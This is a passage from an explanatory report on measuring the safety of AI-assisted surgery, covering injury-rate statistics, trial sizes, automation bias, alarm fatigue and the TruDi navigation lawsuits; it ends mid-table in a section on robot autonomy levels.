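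A score also needs a baseline for comparison. In a test on colorectal surgery, vision-language models had to identify when an event occurred in a clip of up to five minutes, and answers within five seconds counted as correct. The best of three models was right 43% of the time. GPT-5.5 was right 21% of the time when given the question without the video, so guessing could account for a good part of the score. The five-second limit also counts an error of six seconds the same as one of several minutes.

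### Best practices and what they would cost

The experts agreed on 124 best practices, keeping only those that more than 80% of participants supported. Several address the problems above directly:

- Choose the metrics, thresholds and method of averaging before seeing any results.
- Keep all data from one patient in the same part of the dataset, and use the final test set only once.
- Report a temporal metric beside the frame-by-frame score.
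- Calculate uncertainty at the level of patients or operations, never frames.
- Report the result for the worst-performing group that matters clinically.
- State what level of performance would be good enough, and which kinds of error would rule out clinical use.

Reinke and colleagues present these practices as options, not requirements, and do not estimate how much effort they would take. The effort varies greatly, and there is little excuse for omitting two of them. A hierarchical bootstrap reuses scores that the team already has, so it needs only a few lines of code and little computing time. Splitting the data by patient also takes little effort, although it can lower an inflated score, as the fall from 0.74 to 0.55 showed.

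Adding operations to a test set takes a lot of expert time. The London test recordings of Liu, Shi and colleagues lasted 109 minutes on average. If an expert took as long to label the phases as to watch the video, enlarging a test set from ten such recordings to 100, with two experts labelling each, would take about 330 hours. The confidence interval would become about a third as wide. Outlining anatomy by hand would take far longer per minute of video.

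Teams can get more from the same labelling effort by spreading it over more patients. If r is 0.5, 22 frames from each of 100 operations would be worth about 190 independent frames, compared with 20 for a similar number of frames from ten operations. But detecting flicker requires labels for continuous stretches of video, so a sensible compromise would be to label a few frames from many operations and some complete sequences around the steps where a mistake would do the most harm.

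Some items on the list have stronger evidence than the list as a whole. The main experiments used bowel and gallbladder videos and covered only pitfalls in aggregation and reporting. Smaller examples illustrate most of the other pitfalls. Between 46% and 70% of the experts took part in each round, and most worked in Europe. They agreed on what they consider sound practice, but nobody has tested whether teams that follow the advice build models that work better in the operating room.

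The study also did not test whether a higher Dice score or a steadier output leads to fewer injuries. Reinke and colleagues call for validation against patient outcomes. Because serious injuries are rare, this requires far more operations than any of these test sets contain.

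## How many operations it takes to show that a serious injury is rare

A team that uses a new method in 100 gallbladder removals without injuring a bile duct has learned little about the method's safety. At an injury rate of 0.4%, surgeons working without the method would have a 67% chance of completing 100 operations with no injury.

### What a run without injuries shows

Suppose that every operation carries the same risk of injury, p, and that the operations are independent. The chance of no injury in n operations is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the injury rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. If the true rate were any higher, a run without injuries would happen less than one time in 20. Solving for p gives

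p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Consecutive operations without injury | 95% upper limit on the injury rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The approximation 3/n is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons because many were reporting keyhole operations with no complications at all. Eypasch and colleagues applied it to published series of appendix and gallbladder removals in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The upper limits they calculated ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100.

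Showing that the rate of serious injury is below 0.3% takes about 1,000 consecutive operations without one. If one injury occurs, the requirement rises to about 1,580 operations, and with two, to about 2,100. Even a method with a true injury rate of 0.1%, well below the limit, has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 operations without an injury, so developers should plan for a larger test that allows a few injuries.

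The operations also have to be independent. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on sensors for self-driving cars, applies the same bound and counts a whole recording as one unit when its frames are related. In surgery the unit is the operation, and even 1,000 operations by one expert surgeon are weak evidence of the injury rate among other surgeons.

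### Comparing two groups of patients

A run without injuries can show that a rate is low, but not that the method lowered it. For that, researchers need a comparison group, and the number of patients in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the injury rates without and with the method. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, meaning a method with no effect would appear to make a difference in 5% of trials. The value 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

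*The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* reports a 0.4% rate of bile duct injuries of all kinds in planned operations. A trial would need about 11,700 patients per group to detect a fall to 0.2%, with about 47 injuries expected in one group and 23 in the other.

| Rate without the method | Rate with the method | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.4% | 5,800 |
| 0.4% | 0.2% | 11,700 |
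| 0.4% | 0.3% | 54,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,100 |

These numbers do not allow for differences between surgeons. If researchers assign all of a surgeon's patients to the same group, they have to multiply the number of patients by 1 + (m − 1)r, the same factor as for related video frames, where m is now the number of operations per surgeon and r is the correlation between the outcomes of one surgeon's patients. With 50 operations per surgeon and a correlation of only 0.01, the trial would need 17,500 patients per group. Randomly assigning each surgeon's patients to either group avoids most of this increase, but a surgeon who learns from the software may also operate differently on patients assigned to surgery without it.

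Few surgical trials come near this size. *Laparoscopic cholecystectomy using a wireless intelligent endoscopic system* enrolled 43 patients per group and used a blood marker of inflammation as its main outcome, because bile duct injury was too rare. Even with no injuries in a group of 43, the upper limit on the injury rate would be 6.7%. Visconti-Lopez writes in *Safety culture in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* that several established safety recommendations rest on expert consensus for the same reason.

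### Non-inferiority when the harm is permanent

Some methods are meant to provide a benefit other than fewer injuries, such as a shorter operation, and their developers only want to show that injuries do not increase. No trial can rule out every increase, however small, so researchers choose a non-inferiority margin, the smallest increase that the trial must rule out. The trial succeeds if the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below the margin.

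With a margin of 0.1 percentage points, a successful trial could still fail to rule out almost one extra permanent injury per 1,000 operations. That would be nearly 800 a year if surgeons used the method for every gallbladder removal in the United States. The table shows the approximate trial size if the true injury rate is 0.4% in both groups, again with 80% power.

| Margin | Injury rate at the margin | Patients per group |
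|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.5% | 62,500 |
| 0.2 points | 0.6% | 15,600 |
| 0.4 points | 0.8% | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 1.4% | 625 |

Even if a trial with 625 patients per group succeeds, it may not rule out a tripling of the injury rate. Whether a margin is acceptable depends on what patients get in return. Saving a few minutes would hardly justify one extra cut duct per 1,000 operations, but preventing deaths from bleeding might.

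A non-inferiority trial can also succeed because surgeons use the method poorly. If they ignore the display, both groups receive nearly the same treatment and will have similar injury rates. Increases in the injury rate can also go unnoticed across software updates if developers compare each version only with the one before. Five updates that each add 0.05 percentage points would raise the rate from 0.4% to 0.65%, even though each stayed within a margin of 0.1 points. Comparing each version with surgery without the software would show the total increase.

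### The 1993 limits on testing software

Aviation engineers faced a much harder version of this problem, because some aircraft computers had to fail less than once per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers running one copy continuously would wait 1.1 million years on average for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

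Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. They imagined an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. Even odds of a billion hours without failure therefore require a billion hours of testing.

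Fixing faults as they appear does not avoid the problem, because the common faults appear first and each later fix improves reliability less. In one set of test data, Littlewood and Strigini found that after 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the average.

Running several independently written programs and letting them vote helps less if they tend to fail on the same inputs. If each fails once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, two would fail together only once in a million. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. Two surgical models trained on similar videos would probably also fail on the same inflamed gallbladders.

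These limits are much less severe in surgery, where injuries are far more common than aircraft failures. Butler and Finelli call a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 per hour "low reliability". An injury rate of 0.3% in a one-hour operation falls into this range, and 1,000 operations are enough to test it. Testing the aviation requirement at the same level of confidence would take about three billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery as a field where a moderately dependable machine could reduce the current risk. Looking back in 2011, they wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible.

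The 1993 argument applies again when the requirement is stricter. If a robot may cause at most one injury in 100,000 operations, it would take 300,000 operations without an injury to show that it meets this limit. Updates make the task harder, because a fix can introduce a new fault worse than the old one.

### Surrogate endpoints

Researchers can reduce the number of operations needed by measuring something more common than injury, concentrating on difficult cases or using evidence from elsewhere, but each approach adds an assumption.

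A surrogate endpoint is a measure that a trial uses in place of the injury because it is easier to observe. In gallbladder removal, the obvious candidate is the critical view of safety. If software raised the share of operations with an adequate view from 15% to 30%, a trial could detect the change with about 120 patients per group, roughly a hundredth of the number needed if it measured injuries.

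There is only weak evidence for the assumption that software which improves the critical view of safety also reduces injuries. The studies that Burns and colleagues reviewed were inconclusive. *The critical view of safety during laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, an Italian study of 604 operations, did find a link. Surgeons had not used the view in 54.6% of operations with a bile duct injury or bleeding, compared with 25.8% of the others. But only 11 patients had these complications, and if surgeons had used the view in two more of their operations, the 54.6% would have been 36%.

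Difficult anatomy alone could also produce such a difference, since it raises the risk of injury and can prevent surgeons from obtaining the view, as Nassar, Ng and colleagues (2020) note in *Achieving the critical view of safety in the difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*. Software could even increase how often surgeons obtain the view while causing harm, if they kept dissecting badly inflamed tissue until the display showed that they had obtained it. A trial that uses the view as its endpoint should therefore also record how often surgeons stop and choose a safer operation.

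A composite endpoint counts patients who have any of several complications. *A Composite Endpoint of Liver Surgery (CELS)* combines heavy blood loss, bile leak, liver failure and bleeding after the operation. A trial would need 410 patients to detect a halving of the risk if it used the composite, 756 if it used bile leak alone and 4,879 if it used bleeding after the operation alone. A composite works only if the method does not reduce one complication while increasing another. For a video method, a fall in minor bleeding could hide a rise in cut ducts.

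### Near misses

A near miss is an error that could have caused an injury but did not, such as a clip on the wrong duct that the surgeon notices and removes. Suppose near misses occur in 8% of operations and there is one injury for every 20 near misses. A study would need about 550 patients per group to detect a halving of the near-miss rate.

This approach assumes that near misses have the same causes as injuries and that the ratio between them stays constant. Shared causes are plausible for bile duct injury, since most cases start with mistaken anatomy, but a constant ratio is doubtful for software that changes how carefully surgeons check. If near misses fell from 8% to 4% but surgeons who trusted the display caught fewer of their mistakes, the ratio might rise from one injury per 20 near misses to one per 10, leaving the injury rate at 0.4%.

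Hindsight can also distort the count of near misses, because an ordinary event looks like a warning once a reviewer knows that an injury followed. Reviewers should therefore examine operations with and without injuries, and mark near misses without knowing the outcome.

### Enriched sets of difficult cases

An enriched test set contains a higher proportion of difficult cases than ordinary practice. If 2% of patients have a rare duct anatomy, developers would need about 15,000 consecutive operations to find 300 such patients, but they could instead search the archives of many hospitals. If the model made no dangerous error in those 300 cases, the upper limit on its error rate in this group would be 1%, so the group would add at most 0.02 percentage points to the error rate in ordinary practice.

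To estimate that overall rate, developers must weight each group by its share of real patients. This assumes that they know the shares, that the selected cases are typical of their group and that no important group is missing. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), on testing AI systems in general, notes that existing test cases often do not match the distribution seen in use. Adding up the upper limits for all groups overstates the risk, because the groups are unlikely to all be at their limits. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes this criticism of the rule of three.

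The evidence on which cases to collect is uneven. In one study that Burns and colleagues reviewed, unusual duct anatomy raised the odds of injury about 17-fold, but the study had only about eight injuries, so the confidence interval ran from 3 to 84. In their pooled analysis, acute inflammation raised the odds by 74%. If one patient in five had acute inflammation, about 70% of injuries would still occur in the others, so a test set of only inflamed cases would miss most of the situations in which injuries happen.

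### Simulation

Simulated operations cost little and injure nobody. Butler and Finelli calculated that even their aviation requirement would take only 16 days to test if a system received one input a month in use and each test took a tenth of a second. They warned that few real systems are like this, and that checking whether each answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

The simulation must reproduce the conditions that cause errors, and the program that judges the answers must recognise wrong ones. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that faster computers had made very large simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about the test equipment and the judging program then limit confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) warns that a long run without recorded failures may only mean that the judging program missed them.

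One team in the challenge run by Ding and colleagues trained its model on artificially darkened images, but the model still failed in real low light. Simulated conditions may not match real ones, so simulation is better at finding faults than at showing that injuries are rare.

### Bayesian use of earlier evidence

Bayesian methods combine new results with a prior, which describes what was believed before the test. Suppose that an earlier version of a method completed 2,000 operations without an injury, and that developers count each as half an operation with the new version. After 1,000 new operations without an injury, they can claim 2,000 operations in total, and the upper limit on the injury rate falls from 0.3% to 0.15%.

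The gain depends entirely on the weight of one half, which assumes that the two versions are similar. Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that there was no convincing measure of how similar two programs are. For a learned model, developers can at least run both versions on the same recordings and count how often they disagree, but these recordings may not include rare anatomy.

An analyst who starts without earlier evidence must still choose a prior. After 1,000 operations without an injury, two standard priors meant to express ignorance give average estimates of 0.1% and 0.05% for the injury rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore recommends using all the available information openly.

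In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, then calculate the worst result among all the priors consistent with those beliefs. Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive such worst-case predictions of failure-free operation in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

A cautious prior does not protect against a poor description of the data. Salako (2022) warns in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can make a claim dangerously optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2026) write in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that missing detail can do the same. Their example is a log that records failures but not whether they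 were false alarms or misses. With the same gap in a surgical log, a reader could not tell whether the system had marked safe tissue as dangerous or dangerous tissue as safe.

### Registries

A registry collects routine records from many hospitals, so it can include far more patients than a trial. But the records must capture the injuries, and the patients and surgeons in the two groups must be comparable after statistical adjustment.

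Research on robot-assisted gallbladder removal shows how hard these conditions are to meet, and a learned method would face the same statistical problem. In *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2023), Kalata, Thumma and colleagues studied more than a million Medicare patients and found an injury rate about three times as high in robot-assisted operations as in ordinary keyhole ones, much the same gap as in the Medicare figures given earlier. OR Manager's *Robotic-assisted cholecystectomy raises complication risk in acute care despite similar injury rates* (2025) describes a study of 844,000 operations for acute disease in commercially insured patients, which found similar injury rates for both methods.

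A third study, STITCHES's *Robotic cholecystectomy linked to fewer bile duct injuries in Texas data* (2026), found 0.27 bile duct injuries per 1,000 robot-assisted operations and 0.79 per 1,000 keyhole ones. The 32,740 operations included only 20 injuries, and the confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio ran from 0.13 to 1.00, where 1.00 means no difference. The data also did not include injuries that doctors discovered after the patient went home.

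Surgeons' experience may explain part of the disagreement. In *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy*, 87% of surgeons had done fewer than 10 robot-assisted gallbladder removals, and a surgeon would need to do 300 to 450 to match the injury rate of keyhole surgery. Mullens and colleagues note that the patients may also differ, because supporters of robotic surgery recommend it for harder cases.

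Registries also rely on indirect signs of injury. El-Dhuwaib, Slavin and colleagues (2016), in *Bile duct reconstruction following laparoscopic cholecystectomy in England*, followed 572,223 operations and counted reconstruction of the duct within a year as a sign of major injury. This leaves out patients whose injuries were treated without reconstruction. For researchers to link a change in injuries to a learned method, the registry would also have to record whether the software was running and which version.

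With those details, a registry could detect a large increase quickly. If software tripled the injury rate from 0.2% to 0.6%, about 3,900 operations with it and as many without it would usually be enough to show the difference. If surgeons used the software for a tenth of US gallbladder removals, they would reach that number in less than three weeks. By then, the software would have caused about 16 additional injuries. A registry that counted only reconstructions might take up to a year to show the increase.

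## Whether the surgical team can catch a wrong output

A registry can reveal that a method is dangerous only after the method has injured patients. To prevent those injuries, hospitals mostly rely on the surgeon, who can ignore any output that looks wrong. This safeguard works only when the surgeon notices the error, and in experiments people have missed many wrong outputs.

### What the surgeon needs

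To catch a wrong output, the surgeon has to notice that something may be wrong, have evidence that does not come from the software, have time to examine that evidence, and be willing to overrule the output. If surgeons met each condition in 90% of the cases where they had met the earlier ones, they would catch 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of wrong outputs.

Independent evidence for checking an output is often hard to get. A surgeon who uses a software-drawn outline on a video sees the same image as the software and also chooses the camera angle, so a poor view can mislead both. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes a similar problem in ultrasound, where Edström and colleagues had 20 operators scan the same five patients. The software's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe. Its advice did not improve the operators' biopsy recommendations, which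 were right 69.8% of the time before they saw it and 69.2% afterwards. Five patients are too few for a general estimate.

Other people in the operating room can check the software's output. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) notes that camera-based surgery lets the whole team see what the surgeon sees. It also warns that surgeons who see themselves as the only decision-maker can cause catastrophes by dismissing colleagues' concerns, and that AI could leave a team unsure who is in charge. A nurse who doubts an outline drawn by the software may have to contradict the surgeon as well.

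### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because the software gave no warning. According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, it is more likely when the workload is high, the task is complex and time is short. Various measures reduce it, but none removes it reliably.

The clearest numbers come from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

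| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was correct | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong grade in more than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion. The earlier illustrative calculation assumed that half of all wrong outputs during surgery would reach the tissue. If surgeons behaved like these radiologists, the share would be between 55% and 80%.

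The radiology findings may not apply to surgery, because a surgeon can move the camera or dissect further, while a radiologist has only the image. The experiment's error rate was also unusually high, at 30% of the later suggestions. A product that was wrong far less often would do less harm overall, but its users would have more reason to trust it and might catch a smaller share of its errors.

There is less evidence from surgeons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* reports a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated the answers of five language models to 15 written heart surgery cases. The surgeons then saw experts' reference answers and could change their ratings. They changed 7.57% of the ratings from favourable to unfavourable and only 2.59% the other way, which suggests that they had first accepted some plausible but wrong reasoning,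 though some may have just deferred to the experts. The study did not test surgeons while they were operating, and its models, which included OpenAI's o1, are well behind those of late 2026.

A simple defence is for people to make their own judgement before they see the software's answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested this with lay people (150 in the first experiment), who judged whether defendants were guilty and were given wrong advice by a supposed AI system. The advice misled participants more when they saw it before making their own judgement. A surgeon could similarly name the duct aloud before switching on the outline, but not if the display is always on.

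### Overlays and inattention

Even a correct overlay can make surgeons miss dangers that it does not mark. Dixon, Daly and colleagues (2013), in *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation*, asked 32 surgeons and trainees to guide an endoscope to a target in a cadaver. Fifteen saw anatomical outlines over the video, and 17 saw the plain video. The researchers had placed two unexpected things, a loose screw and a sign of a serious complication, in clear view near the target.

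Of the 17 who saw the plain video, 12 noticed at least one of the two, compared with only one of the 15 who had the overlay. Yet the overlay group came closer to the target, with a median error of 2.1 mm instead of 4.1 mm, so anyone who measured only accuracy would have concluded that the overlay made surgery safer.

Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to see something in plain view because attention is elsewhere. It affected both groups, since five of the 17 without the overlay also missed both objects. Because the outlines were correct, the experiment does not show how often surgeons would notice a wrong one.

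### Loss of skill

Surgeons can judge a doubtful output only if they can still read the anatomy without the software's help. They also need this skill when the software abstains or fails to start, as it did in two of the eight pituitary operations described earlier.

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight such growths. In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

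The comparison was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. It also covered only a few months on either side, and nobody knows whether the doctors would have recovered their skills by working without the software for a while.

*The digital scalpel* compares the risk in surgery to that in aviation, where pilots who rely heavily on autopilot can lose manual skill and awareness of what the aircraft is doing. Surgical trainees may never acquire the skill. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* notes that a trainee who receives constant prompts may complete an operation without learning the anatomy or how to handle a failure, and proposes checking whether trainees still perform well without the guidance.

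### When most alarms are false

Some methods give a warning instead of a continuous display. Suppose that software sounds an alarm when the surgeon is about to injure the bile duct. It has a sensitivity of 95%, so it sounds in 95% of the operations in which an injury would otherwise happen. Its specificity is also 95%, so it sounds in only 5% of the others. With an injury rate of 0.4%, 10,000 operations would produce the following:

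| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury would happen | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| No injury would happen | 498 | 9,462 | 9,960 |
| All operations | 536 | 9,464 | 10,000 |

Of the 536 alarms, 38 (7.1%) are true. A surgeon who removes 100 gallbladders a year would hear roughly five alarms a year and a true one every two or three years. The chance that the first ten alarms would all be false is 48%.

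These alarms would still deserve attention. If a wrong cut does 1,000 units of harm, a 7% chance of one justifies, under the earlier rule for second looks, a second look that does up to about 70 units of harm, seven times the benefit of a correct cut in that example. But after many false alarms, people respond more slowly or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue. If surgeons ignored half of the alarms, the software could prevent at most 19 of the 40 injuries instead of 38.

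Alarms are already frequent in operating rooms. Schmid, Goepfert and colleagues recorded 8,975 alarms from patient monitors and anaesthesia machines during 25 heart operations, or 1.2 a minute (*The wolf is crying in the operating room*, 2011). About 80% had no effect on treatment.

The specificity would have to rise to 99.6% for half of the bile duct alarms to be true. Developers could also limit the alarm to high-risk patients. In a group with an injury rate of 2%, the original software's alarms would be true 28% of the time, but patients outside the group would get no warning.

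### The TruDi sinus navigation system

TruDi, the navigation system in the injury reports discussed earlier, tracks instruments during sinus surgery, where the eyes, brain and carotid arteries are millimetres away. *Acclarent Launches First AI-Powered ENT Navigation Technology*, Surgical Robotics Technology's launch announcement for Acclarent's 2021 update, describes two features based on machine learning. TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the scan so that the system can warn the surgeon when an instrument comes near them. TruPath calculates the shortest route that reaches a target without crossing bone.

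The Reuters investigation of February 2026, which Tuoi Tre News reprinted, compared reports to the FDA from before and after this change. In the roughly three years before the change, the agency received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports alleged that TruDi had misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. Fluid from around the brain leaked through one patient's nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two suffered strokes after damage to a major artery.

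Both stroke patients sued in Texas. The same surgeon had treated them, using a small balloon to widen a sinus opening. Erin Ralph had her operation in June 2022. Her lawsuit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, who injured a carotid artery. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Doctors later removed part of her skull to give her swelling brain room, according to an appeal for donations.

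Donna Fernihough's lawsuit alleges that a carotid artery "blew" during her operation in May 2023. It also alleges that during the product's development, Acclarent's president wanted AI as "a marketing tool", the surgeon warned of unresolved problems, and the company aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify these allegations. The surgeon had been a paid consultant to Acclarent since 2014 and received more than $550,000 in fees through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi.

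Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Its owner, Integra LifeSciences, says the FDA reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. Integra also says no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury.

Little has become public since. The AI Incident Database added Ralph's case in March as *Acclarent TruDi Navigation System Was Alleged to Have Misguided Sinus Surgery* (2026), which lists the Reuters article as its only report. Neither lawsuit appears by name in Integra LifeSciences' *COMMITMENTS AND CONTINGENCIES*, a note on legal matters filed in late February. Both suits were under way when Reuters published its article, and neither appears to have led to a ruling or settlement by early December 2026.

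### Why the reports cannot establish the cause

The rise from eight reports to 100 is hard to interpret because Reuters gives no figures for how often surgeons used TruDi. Reports increased roughly ninefold, from about 2.7 a year before the change to 25 a year after it. If surgeons used TruDi in 5,000 operations a year throughout, the reporting rate rose from 0.05% to 0.5% of operations. If use instead grew from 1,000 to 10,000 operations a year, the rate fell slightly, from 0.27% to 0.25%. Either is possible in a country where, according to *Microdebrider complications in sinus surgery*, surgeons perform more than 250,000 sinus operations a year.

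The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* states that the reports are not meant for calculating rates, following them over time or comparing devices. Several reports may describe the same incident, and some are not confirmed when investigated. Medtronic, for example, reviewed 16 reports that its AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms and concluded that the monitors had missed an abnormal rhythm in only one case.

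Wrong positions were also a common complaint about sinus navigation before TruDi used machine learning. *Image-Guided Surgical Device Failures in Functional Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2022) analysed 1,873 reports from 2016 to 2020 and found that imprecision was the most frequent malfunction, at 21.1%.

The way TruDi tracks instruments gives a further reason to doubt that its two learned features are at fault when the screen shows an instrument in the wrong place. According to the FDA's clearance summary for the 2023 version, reproduced by Innolitics, a pad generates a magnetic field and a sensor in the instrument's tip picks it up. The software calculates the tip's position from that signal and shows it on the scan after registration. If the learned features only label the scan and plan a route, the more likely cause is the tracking or the registration. The learned features could still contribute,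 for instance if TruSeg drew a structure in the wrong place and the warning came too late.

An ordinary software change can also make a navigation system show an instrument in the wrong place. In September 2023, Acclarent recalled a combination of TruDi software and a scraping instrument called a curette because the screen showed the tip in the wrong position. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists 141 units and gives the cause as "Software Design Change", without mentioning AI. This fault probably does not explain the two strokes, which followed balloon procedures. But the recall may have increased the number of reports, because Acclarent's letter asked customers to report any problems.

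The reports cannot rule out the AI as a cause either, and a wrong position could seriously harm the patient. *Adverse Events Associated With Image-Guided Sinus Navigation in Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2022) covers 1,565 reports on several systems. In those reports, the odds of a cerebrospinal fluid leak were 16.5 times as high with imprecision as with other device problems, though this estimate is based on only 14 leaks and its confidence interval runs from 3.66 to 74. Surgeons were also more likely to stop using the navigation when it was imprecise, so they caught some of the errors.

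It is less clear whether surgical teams catch small errors. *Semi-Quantitative Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (Allen, Talmadge and Citardi, 2024) checked the TruDi navigation system at 98 points in 20 patients. At each point the instrument was touching bone, so the gap between its displayed tip and the nearest bone on the scan gave a measure of the error. The measured error averaged 0.93 mm, and a surgeon's estimates by eye averaged 0.84 mm. The two figures are close, but the surgeon made the estimates afterwards at a computer, without the time pressure of an operation. The method also misses any error along the bone's surface, and the largest error it found was 3 mm.

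TruDi keeps a detailed log of every operation, which Allen and colleagues used to replay the navigation. Similar logs from the operations in the lawsuits, if they survive, could help show where the screen showed the instruments to be. But the software for viewing the logs is not on sale, and Allen's team needed engineers at Biosense Webster, the company that applied for the 2023 clearance, to supply the data.

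Giving up navigation altogether could do more harm than good. *Skull-Base Surgery* cites a meta-analysis in which the odds of a major complication were 64% lower with navigation than without it. A useful study of TruDi would compare operations with and without the learned features, but no such study seems to exist.

### Tests with planted errors

A developer who counts on the surgeon to catch errors can test whether surgeons do. Surgeons perform a realistic simulated operation with software that is usually right, and the testers plant a few wrong outputs. The main result is the share of planted errors that surgeons catch before the step that would do permanent damage, so an error noticed just after cutting counts as missed.

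The test also has to show what happens when the software is right, because a surgeon who distrusts every output would catch all the errors and gain nothing from the method. If the software is wrong in a share e of cases, and the surgeon errs with probability a when it is right and b when it is wrong, then

team error rate = (1 − e)a + eb

Suppose that a surgeon working alone errs in 4% of cases, and that this falls to 2% when the software is correct. If the surgeon errs in half of the cases where the software is wrong, the team does better than the surgeon alone only if the software is wrong in fewer than 4.2% of cases. For a less experienced surgeon who errs in 80% of the cases where the software is wrong, the limit is 2.6%. The same product could help one surgeon and harm another, so testers should report results separately by experience. Novices also make more mistakes on their own, so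 testers should measure each group's error rate without the software.

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the software's result and the final decision. Testers can then count how often the software turned a right decision into a wrong one, and how often it did the opposite. For surgical software, they could pause a simulated operation and ask the surgeon to name the structure before the overlay appears, but only in some runs, because the question may make surgeons more careful.

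Planted errors should resemble real ones. Surgeons can easily reject an outline on the wrong organ, but an outline that includes the edge of the main bile duct, or a navigation display that is off by 3 mm, is much harder to catch. Planted errors should also be rare, because surgeons who have just caught one will look harder for the next. A practical compromise is to plant the first error after a long run of correct outputs and report its result separately from those of later errors.

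Such tests need many surgeons, because each surgeon is fully unsuspecting only for the first error. If 24 of 30 surgeons caught that error, the detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 61% to 92%. Even if all 30 caught it, the true miss rate could be almost 10%.

No published experiment seems to have shown wrong outlines to surgeons of different experience during a realistic gallbladder removal, under time pressure and with the rest of the team present. Existing experiments each cover part of this. Dratsch and colleagues planted wrong advice and compared levels of experience, but they tested radiologists on still images. Dixon and colleagues showed surgeons and trainees correct outlines on real anatomy.

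An afternoon-long simulation also cannot show how surgeons behave after months of using a method that has almost always been right. A hospital could test this by periodically showing its surgeons recorded videos with a few wrong outlines among many correct ones and checking whether they still catch the wrong ones.

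## Safeguards for robots that act on their own

People often miss wrong outputs even when they make every movement themselves. When a robot moves on its own, they have to notice the error and also stop the robot before it reaches the tissue, so designers limit what the robot can do before anyone intervenes.

### Levels of autonomy

An autonomy level describes how much of a task a robot performs without human command. According to *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, Yang and colleagues proposed a scale from 0 (no autonomy) to 5 (full autonomy), and no surgical robot has reached the top. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, used a version that starts at 1, which *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* summarises as follows:

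| Level | Name | What the robot does |
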